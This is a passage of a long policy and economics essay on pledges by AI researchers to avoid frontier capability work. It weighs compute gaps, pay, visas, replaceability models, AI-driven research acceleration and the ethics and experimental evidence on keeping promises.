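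Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and other infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times what it spent on staff, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If half of that went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, research infrastructure cost about $3.8 million a year per employee, around three times the average employee's pay. By this measure, a researcher who leaves gives up access to equipment worth far more than their pay, although few would value the equipment at what it costs.

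### How far public programmes and open models narrow it

The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. According to Allen and Taufer, it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). The centre will mostly coordinate partners and support users, so the award probably buys few chips. Some of NAIRR's resources come from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (GovExec, 2026), so a researcher who has promised not to work for OpenAI may still depend on resources that OpenAI provides.

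In Britain, researchers can use the national AI supercomputers for free. First-time grants provide up to 10,000 GPU-hours and the largest up to a million, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. Ten thousand GPU-hours is enough to run four GPUs for about 15 weeks. OpenAI's research fleet would use a million GPU-hours in about 70 minutes. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours for the main training of V3, a 2024 model that was cheap for its time.

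The UK government (2026) has committed more than £1 billion to expand this capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 chips, an eighth of what OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025. The European Commission plans "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that efforts to widen access would help but were unlikely to narrow the divide in AI research much, and these figures are consistent with that conclusion.

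Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, probably narrow the gap more than public clusters do. Outsiders can retrain them for new purposes or examine their internal workings, and no company can take the downloaded weights away. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model 6–7 months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities, though the lag may differ in other areas. A safety researcher who can tolerate that delay can do a lot with open models, but the largest have around a trillion parameters. Holding one in memory at one byte per parameter takes about 13 H100s, and the typical academic has four GPUs.

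Paid or subsidised access to closed models is easier to arrange but less dependable. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) finds that subsidised access brings more people in but makes them more dependent on the provider. In June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and British firms that had begun building on one of them lost access to it overnight, as the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* recounts. A few outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, can test some models before release, but they usually need the company's consent.

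Outsiders would need more than extra chips to match what lab staff have. *Open Science, Closed Models* found that the contribution of industry co-authors persisted after accounting for funding and compute, and suggests that part of it is practical engineering knowledge that moves with people. If so, a funder could not fully make up a signer's losses with hardware alone.

### What scientists will pay for better research conditions

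Economists have long suspected that scientists accept lower pay in return for more research freedom. Comparing salaries across scientists can't settle this, because the most able people tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one, and compared the offers made to the same person. This held ability constant, at least as employers saw it.

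Among the offers each person received, the jobs that allowed more science, for instance by letting staff publish, paid less. Economists usually put the difference at about 25 percent. The pattern held when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities, so low academic salaries did not explain it. But it depended on comparing offers to the same person, and the sample was small and came from a single field.

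Later work found that the discount varies widely. *The Price of Silence* asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much extra pay they would need to accept an industry job that barred them from publishing. Some would accept without extra pay. Those who published mainly to advance their careers wanted less than those who did it to advance knowledge, and more capable scientists wanted more.

The university jobs that a pledge allows pay less, but they still offer more freedom to choose a topic and publish the results. In Stern's market, better research opportunities partly make up for a lower salary. AI differs for researchers who need large models, because the better-paid jobs also have the better equipment.

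Suppose a researcher would give up 25 percent of a $1.3 million lab salary, or $325,000 a year, for better research conditions. With a salary gap of $1.15 million, G is $825,000 if those conditions are outside the lab and $1.475 million if they are inside it. The 25 percent estimate comes from biologists in the 1990s and may not hold at AI salaries, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. If the better conditions are inside the lab, the people who care most about research could be among the hardest to keep out, even though one might expect money to tempt them least. Matching the lab's salary would also not bring G down to zero for them.

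### What happens when academics move to companies

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census records for 42,000 AI researchers. By 2019, 68 percent worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001. The study compared people who left a university for a company with people who moved between universities, so that everyone in the comparison had chosen to change jobs. Compared with those who stayed in academia, those who joined companies earned 63 percent more and published about 64 percent fewer papers a year by the third year after the move. Their patents rose more than sixfold.

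In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern among 150,000 computer scientists. Five years after joining one of six big technology firms, researchers had cut their publications by about 57 percent relative to those who took tenure-track posts.

It is less clear how joining a company affects the quality of their work. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big firms produced more highly cited AI papers, though they published less overall. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) found that novelty and impact tended to fall after a move. Both could be true if companies publish a few important results and keep most of the rest private.

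These movers accepted publishing much less, so the freedom to publish evidently did not keep them in academia. The data cannot separate the attraction of pay from that of compute. The studies also mostly describe moves made before ChatGPT, and to many kinds of companies. Most academics stayed. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, only about 3.4 percent a year were leaving for industry by the early 2020s, up from 2.2 percent about a decade earlier. Some of those who stayed may value open research highly, while others may never have had an offer.

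### Reputation and skills

Researchers who do good work outside AI labs attract job offers from them. Miserocchi and colleagues studied submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers. They compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers had similar ratings but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. A young researcher who keeps a pledge and publishes well can therefore expect to be more tempted to break it after each success.

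Skills probably work the other way. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and someone who left at the start of that period would have had no practice with training runs at the later scale. A lab may offer them less as their knowledge ages, which lowers G, so the pledge should get easier to keep after a few years away. It is likely to be hardest in the first year or two, when the person can still go back on good terms and knows that the chance won't last.

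Secrecy also makes it harder for lab researchers to leave for a university. After several years of unpublished work, they have little to show an academic hiring committee, although the lab's name on a CV must help somewhat. About 70 percent of those who left academia in Akcigit and colleagues' data were still in industry within five years of leaving, though some no doubt preferred to stay there.

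### The 60-day limit for visa holders

Researchers on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, need an employer to sponsor them. When the job ends, they have a grace period of up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, explains the rules. The grace period ends early if the visa's authorised term runs out, and officials can also shorten it. Workers can use it only once per authorised term. It does not itself allow them to work, but they can often start with a new employer as soon as that employer files a petition.

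The 60-day limit makes it much riskier to quit before finding another job, because that is a short time for a university or small nonprofit to hire anyone. Savings help less than usual because the visa depends on having a job. A researcher with $10 million in vested stock who wants to take an unpaid year to decide what to do next may not be able to spend that year in the United States. Leaving can also set back an employer-sponsored application for permanent residence.

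In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed abolishing the grace period. Affected workers would have to leave as soon as their employment ended, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). The proposal also covers several other work visas, including the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, which some AI researchers hold. In a November filing, the Chamber objected that employers would lose the chance to hire skilled people already in the country. A safety nonprofit would likewise lose the chance to hire someone who has just resigned from a lab on principle.

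It is unclear how many lab researchers this affects. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 55 percent of AI researchers in US industry between 2011 and 2021 were born abroad, but many of them will have become citizens or permanent residents. The visa adds to G only for people who would have to leave a lab without another job lined up. A university researcher on an H-1B keeps their status if they turn down a lab's offer.

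A researcher who has to leave the United States may still end up doing capability work. China's share of top AI researchers rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to a Carnegie China study reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. A Chinese researcher who resigned in California and had to return to China would find plenty of employers there offering capability work.

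### Where safety work ends and capability work begins

The compute gap makes a restraint pledge hard to word. A strict pledge against taking any job at a company that trains frontier models would be easy to check, but it would also rule out most research on unreleased models, including much safety research. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), groups without industrial-scale compute can still study smaller models and efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems.

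For a signer who wants to make AI safer, lost safety work counts against keeping the pledge, just as lost salary does. Someone indifferent to money could break a strict pledge for this reason alone. But a signer who thinks a lab would easily replace them on capability work should, to be consistent, ask whether it would also replace them on safety work. If it would, they lose less by staying out than it seems.

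A loose pledge might forbid only work whose main purpose is to increase capabilities, but a technique developed for safety can also increase them. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Christiano saw it as a step towards systems that do what people want. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which set off much of the commercial race. Christiano has defended the work as good on balance, while critics think it sped up the race. A researcher who had signed the loose pledge could have done all of this work while sincerely believing they had kept it.

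In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with a model's general capability. On those benchmarks, a team can report progress on safety just by making the model more capable.

A more workable pledge would list forbidden activities instead of purposes, such as pretraining, making training more efficient, or training models to be better at AI research. Signers could then take safety jobs at a lab, and colleagues could tell whether they had kept the pledge. The list would need updating as methods change, and it would still miss some cases. A list written in 2017 would probably have left out Christiano's method, because nobody yet knew what it would be used for.

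### Whether to do safety work inside a lab

The best argument for working on safety inside a lab is access. Staff can study a model during training, while the company can still change it, and can test it before the public uses it. They can also object before a release. If managers are undecided about a risk, a trusted colleague with results from the actual model is likely to persuade them more easily than an outsider with results from a smaller one.

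Much of the case against joining a lab for its resources is that the employer controls them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team. A safety researcher at a lab can therefore have less compute than the company's total suggests, and can do little if managers reassign it.

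Critics also argue that safety staff make a lab's products easier to sell and its reputation easier to defend, which could speed up the race those staff worry about. The lab decides what they may publish. Their stock gains value when the company does well, and their closest colleagues are the people building the next model. The pressure may extend beyond the labs' own staff. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), there is evidence that industry's dominance of frontier research has already affected what safety researchers study.

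Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, another frontier lab, to continue the same kind of research. Evidently he concluded that the work needed a different employer, not that it belonged outside the labs. For some projects he was surely right, since nobody can monitor an unreleased model during training without the lab's cooperation. The case for working at a lab is weaker for research that would work about as well on an open-weight model half a year behind the frontier, such as developing a new way to read a model's internal workings. A researcher who takes a lab job for a project like that may be more influenced by the salary than they realise.

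## The argument that someone else will do the work

Many researchers who worry about AI believe that turning down a lab job would change very little, because the lab would hire someone else. This is the replaceability argument:

1. If a signer refuses a job doing capability work, the lab will fill it anyway.
2. The replacement will do about as much as the signer would have done.
3. So refusing changes almost nothing.
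4. So a refusal that costs the signer a lot is pointless.

In the keeping condition, to make this argument is to claim that r, the replaced share, is close to 1. If so, the signer counts almost none of H, the harm their work would do. The claims about hiring are empirical, and they hold better for some jobs than for others. Whether refusing is pointless also depends on how large the harm is and whether the signer has any reason to refuse besides slowing AI down.

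### Whether the lab fills the job

Employers often fail to replace a skilled person who turns them down. The role may stay empty because there is no suitable substitute, according to *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Some employers practise threshold hiring, taking everyone who clears a bar and leaving posts open rather than lowering it. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* suggests that the charity evaluator GiveWell hires roughly like this, so someone who joins it increases its staff by close to one person.

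The evidence on whether frontier AI researchers can be replaced is anecdotal and mixed. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese market for AI researchers, a headhunter estimated that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. An employer that lost one of them to a pledge would struggle to find another. But a ByteDance employee said in the same article that the company's Seed group deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas. If a rival hires away one whole team, the other can take over.

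A single company's ability to refill its posts doesn't show whether the field can replace researchers who give up capability work. Meta hired 778 research scientists in twelve months and lost 785, according to LinkedIn-based figures in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026). It replaced nearly everyone who left, but many of the new hires presumably came from other labs, and moves between labs don't increase the total number of people doing capability work.

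Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), that a replacement usually leaves a job of their own, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. Suppose a signer turns down OpenAI, which hires from Google instead. If Google then hires a university researcher who was not doing capability work, the field has as many capability researchers as if the signer had said yes. If Google leaves its post empty, the field has one fewer. The effect of the signer's refusal therefore depends on whether it eventually draws in someone new to capability work.

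### Whether the replacement does as much

The lab presumably made its first offer to the person it thought best, so the replacement will tend to be somewhat worse. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week and whose replacement would save nine. By taking the job, the charity worker saves one extra life a week, and r is 0.9.

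Small departures from perfect replacement add up. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a refusal brings a new person into the field, and that this person does 90 percent as much work. Then r is 0.72. If the search takes six months out of a job that would have lasted four years, r falls to 0.63. The signer in the first section's example kept the pledge only if r was 0.35 or lower, so 0.63 would still be too high.

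Even a high r does not make a refusal pointless. 80,000 Hours points out that half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. A signer who values the harm of their work (H) at $20 million and thinks others would do 90 percent of it anyway (r) still averts $2 million worth by refusing, which is more than the $1.15 million that a year at a frontier lab typically adds to pay. People who use the replaceability argument to justify a job therefore need to state their estimates of both H and r.

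### What happens in the labour market

Economists can use two elasticities to express the chance that a newcomer enters the field. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay goes up by 1 percent. The size of the elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay goes up by 1 percent.

Suppose L researchers do capability work at pay w, and one of them withdraws and will not return at any wage. The labs are now one person short, so they raise pay slightly, by Δw. The rise attracts εL(Δw/w) newcomers and leads the labs to give up ηL(Δw/w) posts. Pay stops rising when newcomers and abandoned posts together make up for the one missing person:

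(ε + η) × L × (Δw/w) = 1

Employment therefore falls by η/(ε + η), and newcomers replace the remaining ε/(ε + η). In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn uses the same ratio to argue that replacement is usually incomplete.

If 100 people withdraw from a field of 10,000, the results look like this:

| ε | η | Rise in pay | Posts lost | Newcomers | r, by headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
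| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 20 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4% | 71 | 29 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.3% | 33 | 67 | 0.67 |

The signer in the first section's example would break the pledge in the top row and keep it in the third, even though the signer and their beliefs about AI are the same in both rows.

Nobody appears to have estimated either elasticity for frontier AI research. The supply of researchers probably responds little to pay within a year, because training one takes a long time. It probably responds much more over a decade, because pay can influence which field students choose. So r should be lower for a short refusal than for a long one.

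On the demand side, Anthropic spends nearly six times as much on chips and other infrastructure as on staff, so a rise in researchers' pay adds little to its total costs. Leaving expensive chips underused to save on salaries would also make little sense. Both points suggest a low η, which raises r even when new researchers are scarce, as the bottom row shows. With threshold hiring, in contrast, employers want everyone above the bar, so η is very large and r is near zero. A training programme with a fixed number of places and a long waiting list stays the same size if one applicant withdraws, so r is 1. The appropriate r therefore differs between a student who turns down such a place and a pretraining lead who resigns.

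With the elasticities in the third row, pay would also rise by about 14 percent if a tenth of the field withdrew. A pledge that many people kept would therefore increase the temptation, G, for each of them.

### When AI does the missing person's work

The formula counts people, and research output can fall by less than the number of researchers does. Suppose AI systems take over a fraction a of the work that a missing researcher would have done. Then

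r = 1 − (1 − a) × η/(ε + η)

When ε is 0.2 and η is 0.5, r is 0.29 if a is 0, 0.64 if a is 0.5, and 0.93 if a is 0.9. The signer in the example would give up the pledge once AI could take over about 9 percent of their work.

Whether automation weakens or strengthens a researcher's leverage depends on whether the work still requires that person. If AI lets every researcher at a lab get ten times as much done, then when one of them leaves, the lab loses ten times as much work as before.

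METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

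Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. By the time of its stock market listing, it was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it sets at a doubling.

Doubling the pace of progress would take much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training compute also drives progress, so if better algorithms account for the whole speed-up, they must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner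 at the faster pace, so she estimates roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

Other researchers think AI has contributed less. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. He argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as its researchers sped up, and that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs both, even instant coding could at most double their output.

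In Tadepalli's model, a lab that loses 1 percent of its research labour and keeps all its compute progresses about 0.55 percent more slowly. If AI speeds everyone up equally, that percentage stays the same, but the absolute loss is larger because the lab would have been progressing faster. The percentage shrinks only when AI can do the work of the person who left.

For now AI seems unable to do the parts of research that depend on judgment. METR's November update to its capability tests, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Company data also suggest that models do worse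 on real work than on benchmarks. According to Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, benchmark trends imply that models can complete tasks 33 times longer than those they complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI.

An engineer who mostly writes code to a clear specification should therefore assume that a is fairly high. Someone who decides which experiments to run can assume that a is low, and may have more leverage now than ever because AI multiplies the effect of their choices.

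Researchers may not stay hard to replace for long. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Todd, who wrote the 2012 thesis, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. It is risky to extrapolate from such a short series, but if the projection is even roughly right, a researcher who signs a five-year pledge today will be easy to replace for most of that time.

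Once a lab's models can do capability work, the temptation to break a pledge should also shrink, because no lab would pay a researcher $1.3 million a year for that work. Stock already granted is an exception, because if automation makes the lab more valuable, an employee's unvested shares gain value just as refusing to do the work stops making a difference.

### What very high pay shows

Labs pay researchers more than a million dollars a year, which would seem odd if equally good replacements were easy to find. High pay is therefore some evidence that replacements would be worse, but it does not show that they would be much worse, because a small difference in skill is worth a great deal to a company that spends so much on compute.

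Suppose a researcher can save Anthropic 0.1 percent of the almost $10 billion it spends on infrastructure in a quarter, and the next-best candidate can save 0.09 percent. The researcher saves about $10 million a quarter and the other candidate about $9 million, so it is worth paying the researcher up to about $4 million a year more, even though the other candidate would achieve 90 percent of the same savings (r = 0.9).

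Labs also pay to keep people away from rivals. One argument is that they base their offers on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. Suppose two labs are level except for one researcher, who adds a month of progress a year to whichever lab employs them. If the researcher joins the other lab, their old lab goes from a month ahead to a month behind, a loss of two months. If they leave the field, it loses one month. The lab should therefore be willing to pay about twice as much to prevent the move to a rival, even though that move doesn't change the labs' combined progress.

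Chinese companies seem to recruit researchers partly to keep them from competitors. An insider at one large company told 36Kr, in the article that 华尔街见闻 carried, that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was approaching each of them. If they would not join, it encouraged them to found startups and offered to help them find investors, since either outcome would weaken the competitor. The article also describes personnel departments as fairly relaxed about losing staff to investors who lured them away to start companies. One investor remarked that such people were at least not helping a rival. The sources are anonymous and have an interest in a dramatic story, but their accounts suggest that companies pay star researchers partly to keep them from working for others, and that this part of their pay does not indicate how much a refusal to do capability work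 would slow the field.

Rival labs often want a new hire's knowledge of how another lab trains its models, such as how it mixes its data and which approaches have failed. When researchers change employers, this knowledge spreads and speeds up the whole field. A researcher who keeps the pledge and leaves for a university doesn't take that knowledge to a competitor, and neither does the person the old lab hires as a replacement. Refusing to move between labs may therefore be harder for someone else to offset than refusing a particular job, at least until another person with the same knowledge moves.

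High pay is fairly good evidence that a researcher is valuable to one company, but much weaker evidence about r for the field. A researcher who turns down $100 million can't infer from the size of the offer that refusing it will noticeably delay AI.

### One researcher among thousands

People often combine the replaceability argument with the excuse that one person's share of the work is too small to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover separated the two in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd that this change should excuse the bandits, and concluded that each is responsible for a hundredth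 of the total harm.

By the same reasoning, a researcher on a team of a thousand can't dismiss the harm on the grounds that each member contributes so little. But all the bandits act, and nobody would take a bean in place of one who refused. Glover allowed that "someone else will do it" is sometimes a valid excuse, if the person has counted side effects such as the example they set. He resisted the absolute rule against taking part in an evil, even one that will happen anyway, partly because the rule can put a person's concern for their own virtue ahead of the people who suffer.

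Shelly Kagan's "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) takes a different approach to small contributions. In one example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. One customer's purchase probably changes nothing, but it has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so its expected effect is an order for one chicken. A lab might similarly need 25 more researchers before it could start another project. If the lab had no spare candidates and nobody knew how close it was to 25, one refusal would have a 1 in 25 chance of stopping the project. 80,000 Hours uses similar reasoning to explain why one worker can matter in a large labour market. If a thousand withdrawals have an effect, the expected effect of each is a thousandth of the total.

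This answers the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, but not the excuse that someone else will do the work. If the lab has 40 suitable applicants for 25 places, one applicant dropping out has no chance of stopping the work.

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that some collective harms have no sharp threshold for a single act to cross. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), she argued that an act can still help to bring about an outcome if the outcome might not happen because too few people act that way. On this view, refusing capability work can help to slow AI even if no single refusal delays any model. But there must be a real possibility that enough others will refuse, so the view gives little support to a researcher who is sure that nobody else ever will. This condition makes joint refusal the natural answer to the argument that someone else will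 do the work.

### George's job offer

Bernard Williams's 1973 story of George is the philosophical case closest to a restraint pledge. George is a chemist in poor health who has young children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously.

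In the terms of the keeping condition, George has a large G, and r is above 1. Someone who cared only about results would tell him to take the job. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions that we don't have for other people's. He also argued that it attacks George's integrity to ask him to set aside the convictions that guide his life whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would bring better results.

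MacAskill responds to Williams while arguing that altruistic people should sometimes take well-paid but morally controversial jobs and give the money away. He imagines Sophie, an engineer who could join a petrochemical company. If she refuses, somebody else will do the same work and cause the same emissions, or more. If she takes the job and donates most of her pay, she makes nobody worse off and some people better off, so he thinks even the people climate change will harm most would want her to take it. He grants that integrity may give George a strong reason to refuse, but he argues that many people have no deep commitment against their industry and that working in it would not violate their integrity.

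Someone who has signed a restraint pledge cannot claim that exemption, because signing is about as clear a statement of such a commitment as a person can make. MacAskill's argument about harm also fits capability work imperfectly, because it requires that Sophie do no more damage than her replacement. A lab picks the candidate it expects to advance its models most, so a researcher who accepts and works hard will probably advance them somewhat more than the runner-up would. A researcher could deliberately do less, but would then be deceiving the employer.

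Like the labour-market model, his case depends on competition for the job. He also notes that controversial work has to pay more because fewer people want it, which is a reason to doubt that there are always many other candidates. A job can be both unpopular and competitive if high pay has attracted more candidates than there are posts, but someone has to check that it has.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its mind

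Todd and MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, and replaceability was one of its first ideas. In its early days, the organisation sometimes told people to compare themselves only with whoever would otherwise take the job, and suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero. It also used this reasoning as part of a defence of potentially harmful jobs.

The argument's founders had reasons to doubt it from the start. Todd's 2012 thesis showed that comparing two candidates misses the chain of job moves that follows a hire. A later analysis of supply and demand concluded that the number of jobs one entrant creates varies by occupation. It estimated under half a job in fields such as banking, where workers can easily move elsewhere, and perhaps half a job to one job in charities, where people strongly prefer to stay.

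In the 2015 article, Todd withdrew the simple version and apologised for not having done so sooner. He now thought the importance of replacement was highly uncertain, and that nobody should rely on it without researching the particular job, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if the candidate said no. He still believed that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but the simple version had mistakenly treated it as close to nothing. He worried that this had put people off jobs at useful organisations, including his own.

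Two years later, Todd and MacAskill wrote that it is nearly always a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the overall benefits seem greater. Both had written at length in favour of weighing consequences, and both still believed in replacement, but they had lost confidence in people's ability to estimate it, particularly when a salary depends on the answer.

### Taking part and breaking a promise

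A person can share responsibility for harm without making it any worse. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong for someone else to shoot the victim first, even though the victim would die either way. Most moral theories that are not based only on results support this conclusion.

A researcher who sees capability work this way has a reason to refuse that does not depend on r. It counts in full, separately from (1 − r)H, because it applies however many other people are waiting to do the work. The signer in the first section's example was $0.45 million short of keeping the pledge at r = 0.8, so a dislike of taking part worth that much would be enough. How strong the reason should be is disputable, because capability researchers rarely intend harm and many expect their work to do good. It is stronger for someone like Hubinger, who thinks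 the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent, than for a colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary.

Signing a pledge gives a researcher an additional reason to avoid capability work. Suppose you promise a friend not to sell their letters to a newspaper, then learn that someone else with copies is about to sell them. The letters will appear whatever you do, but if you sell yours, you have still broken your word. The replaceability argument shows at most that your friend loses little from your sale. People also make promises partly so that others can rely on them without wondering what the promiser will calculate later.

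Signers who discover only after signing the argument that someone else will do the work rarely have a good excuse for breaking the pledge, because the argument is old and they could have considered it beforehand. A change in the facts is a stronger reason to reconsider. Someone who promised in 2024 to stay out of capability work to slow it down, and who finds in 2028 that AI does nearly all of it, could reasonably ask whether the promise still has a purpose. They could raise this openly with the people they made the promise to, who might release them.

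## Experiments on promises, money and the replacement excuse

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI researchers who pledged to avoid capability work. But economists have tested most of the terms of the keeping condition separately, usually on students and with small sums at stake. Their results suggest that many people keep a promise even when nobody is watching, and that the thought "someone else will do it" changes the decisions of some people, but far from all.

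### Promises that cost money to keep

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) introduced a game in which one student could accept $5 for each of them or trust an anonymous partner. A trusted partner could take $14 and leave the first student nothing, or take $10 and give the first student a five-in-six chance of $12. Being trustworthy therefore cost the partner $4. Without communication, 44 percent of partners chose the trustworthy option. When partners could first send a note in their own words, many promised to be trustworthy, and the share rose to 67 percent.

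The extra 23 percentage points are evidence about P, the discomfort of breaking one's word. They could also reflect R, the loss of reputation, if the students worried about what the experimenters would think of them. *Comment on “Promises and Partnership”* reports repeating the game with a double-blind procedure, so that the experimenters did not know who had done what. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Someone who signs a restraint pledge anonymously, and for whom R is therefore close to zero, may still feel bound by it.

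Economists disagree about where P comes from. Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone who expects them to. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested this by letting pairs of students exchange messages and then giving some students a new partner, who didn't know about the switch. The new partner had often received a promise too, but from someone else. If guilt were the whole explanation, students should have been almost as generous to these partners as to partners they had made a promise to themselves. About three-quarters of students were generous to a partner they had made a promise to. Only a little over half were generous to a new partner who had received someone else's promise, about the same as for new partners who had received none. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake.

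In later experiments that changed only what the recipient expected, people also kept a promise more often when they thought someone was counting on it. Both motives are probably real. If so, P should be larger for a pledge made to particular people who have said they rely on it than for one made to the public.

How people make the promise matters too. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) repeated their game but replaced the free-form notes with a ready-made promise that partners could only send or withhold. The students then behaved much as they did when they couldn't communicate. This counts against pledges that consist of a standard text and a list of names. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody in the game signed the promise publicly, and a public signature also puts R at stake. Still, organisers could easily ask each signer to write their own statement of what they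 will refuse to do and why.

### Larger sums and the chance of being caught

Experiments on lying suggest that many people give way once the gain, G, is large enough, but that fear of exposure can hide this.

In a common version of these experiments, participants roll a die in private and earn money for reporting a particular number. People lie in this game, but raising the prize doesn't make them lie more. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, suspected that participants feared being caught, so they changed the game. Participants thought of a number, rolled the die, and then reported whether the two matched, so nobody could prove a lie. People lied more in this version, and they lied more often as the prize rose to as much as $50. Kajackaite and Gneezy concluded that many participants have a fixed reluctance to lie, and lie once the money is enough to outweigh it.

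A pledge against work whose main purpose is to advance capabilities has the same weakness as the second game, because only the researcher knows what they think a project is for. A pledge that lists forbidden activities, such as pretraining, is more like the first game, since colleagues might notice a breach. Kajackaite and Gneezy's result suggests that the difference in wording would matter most when the offer is large.

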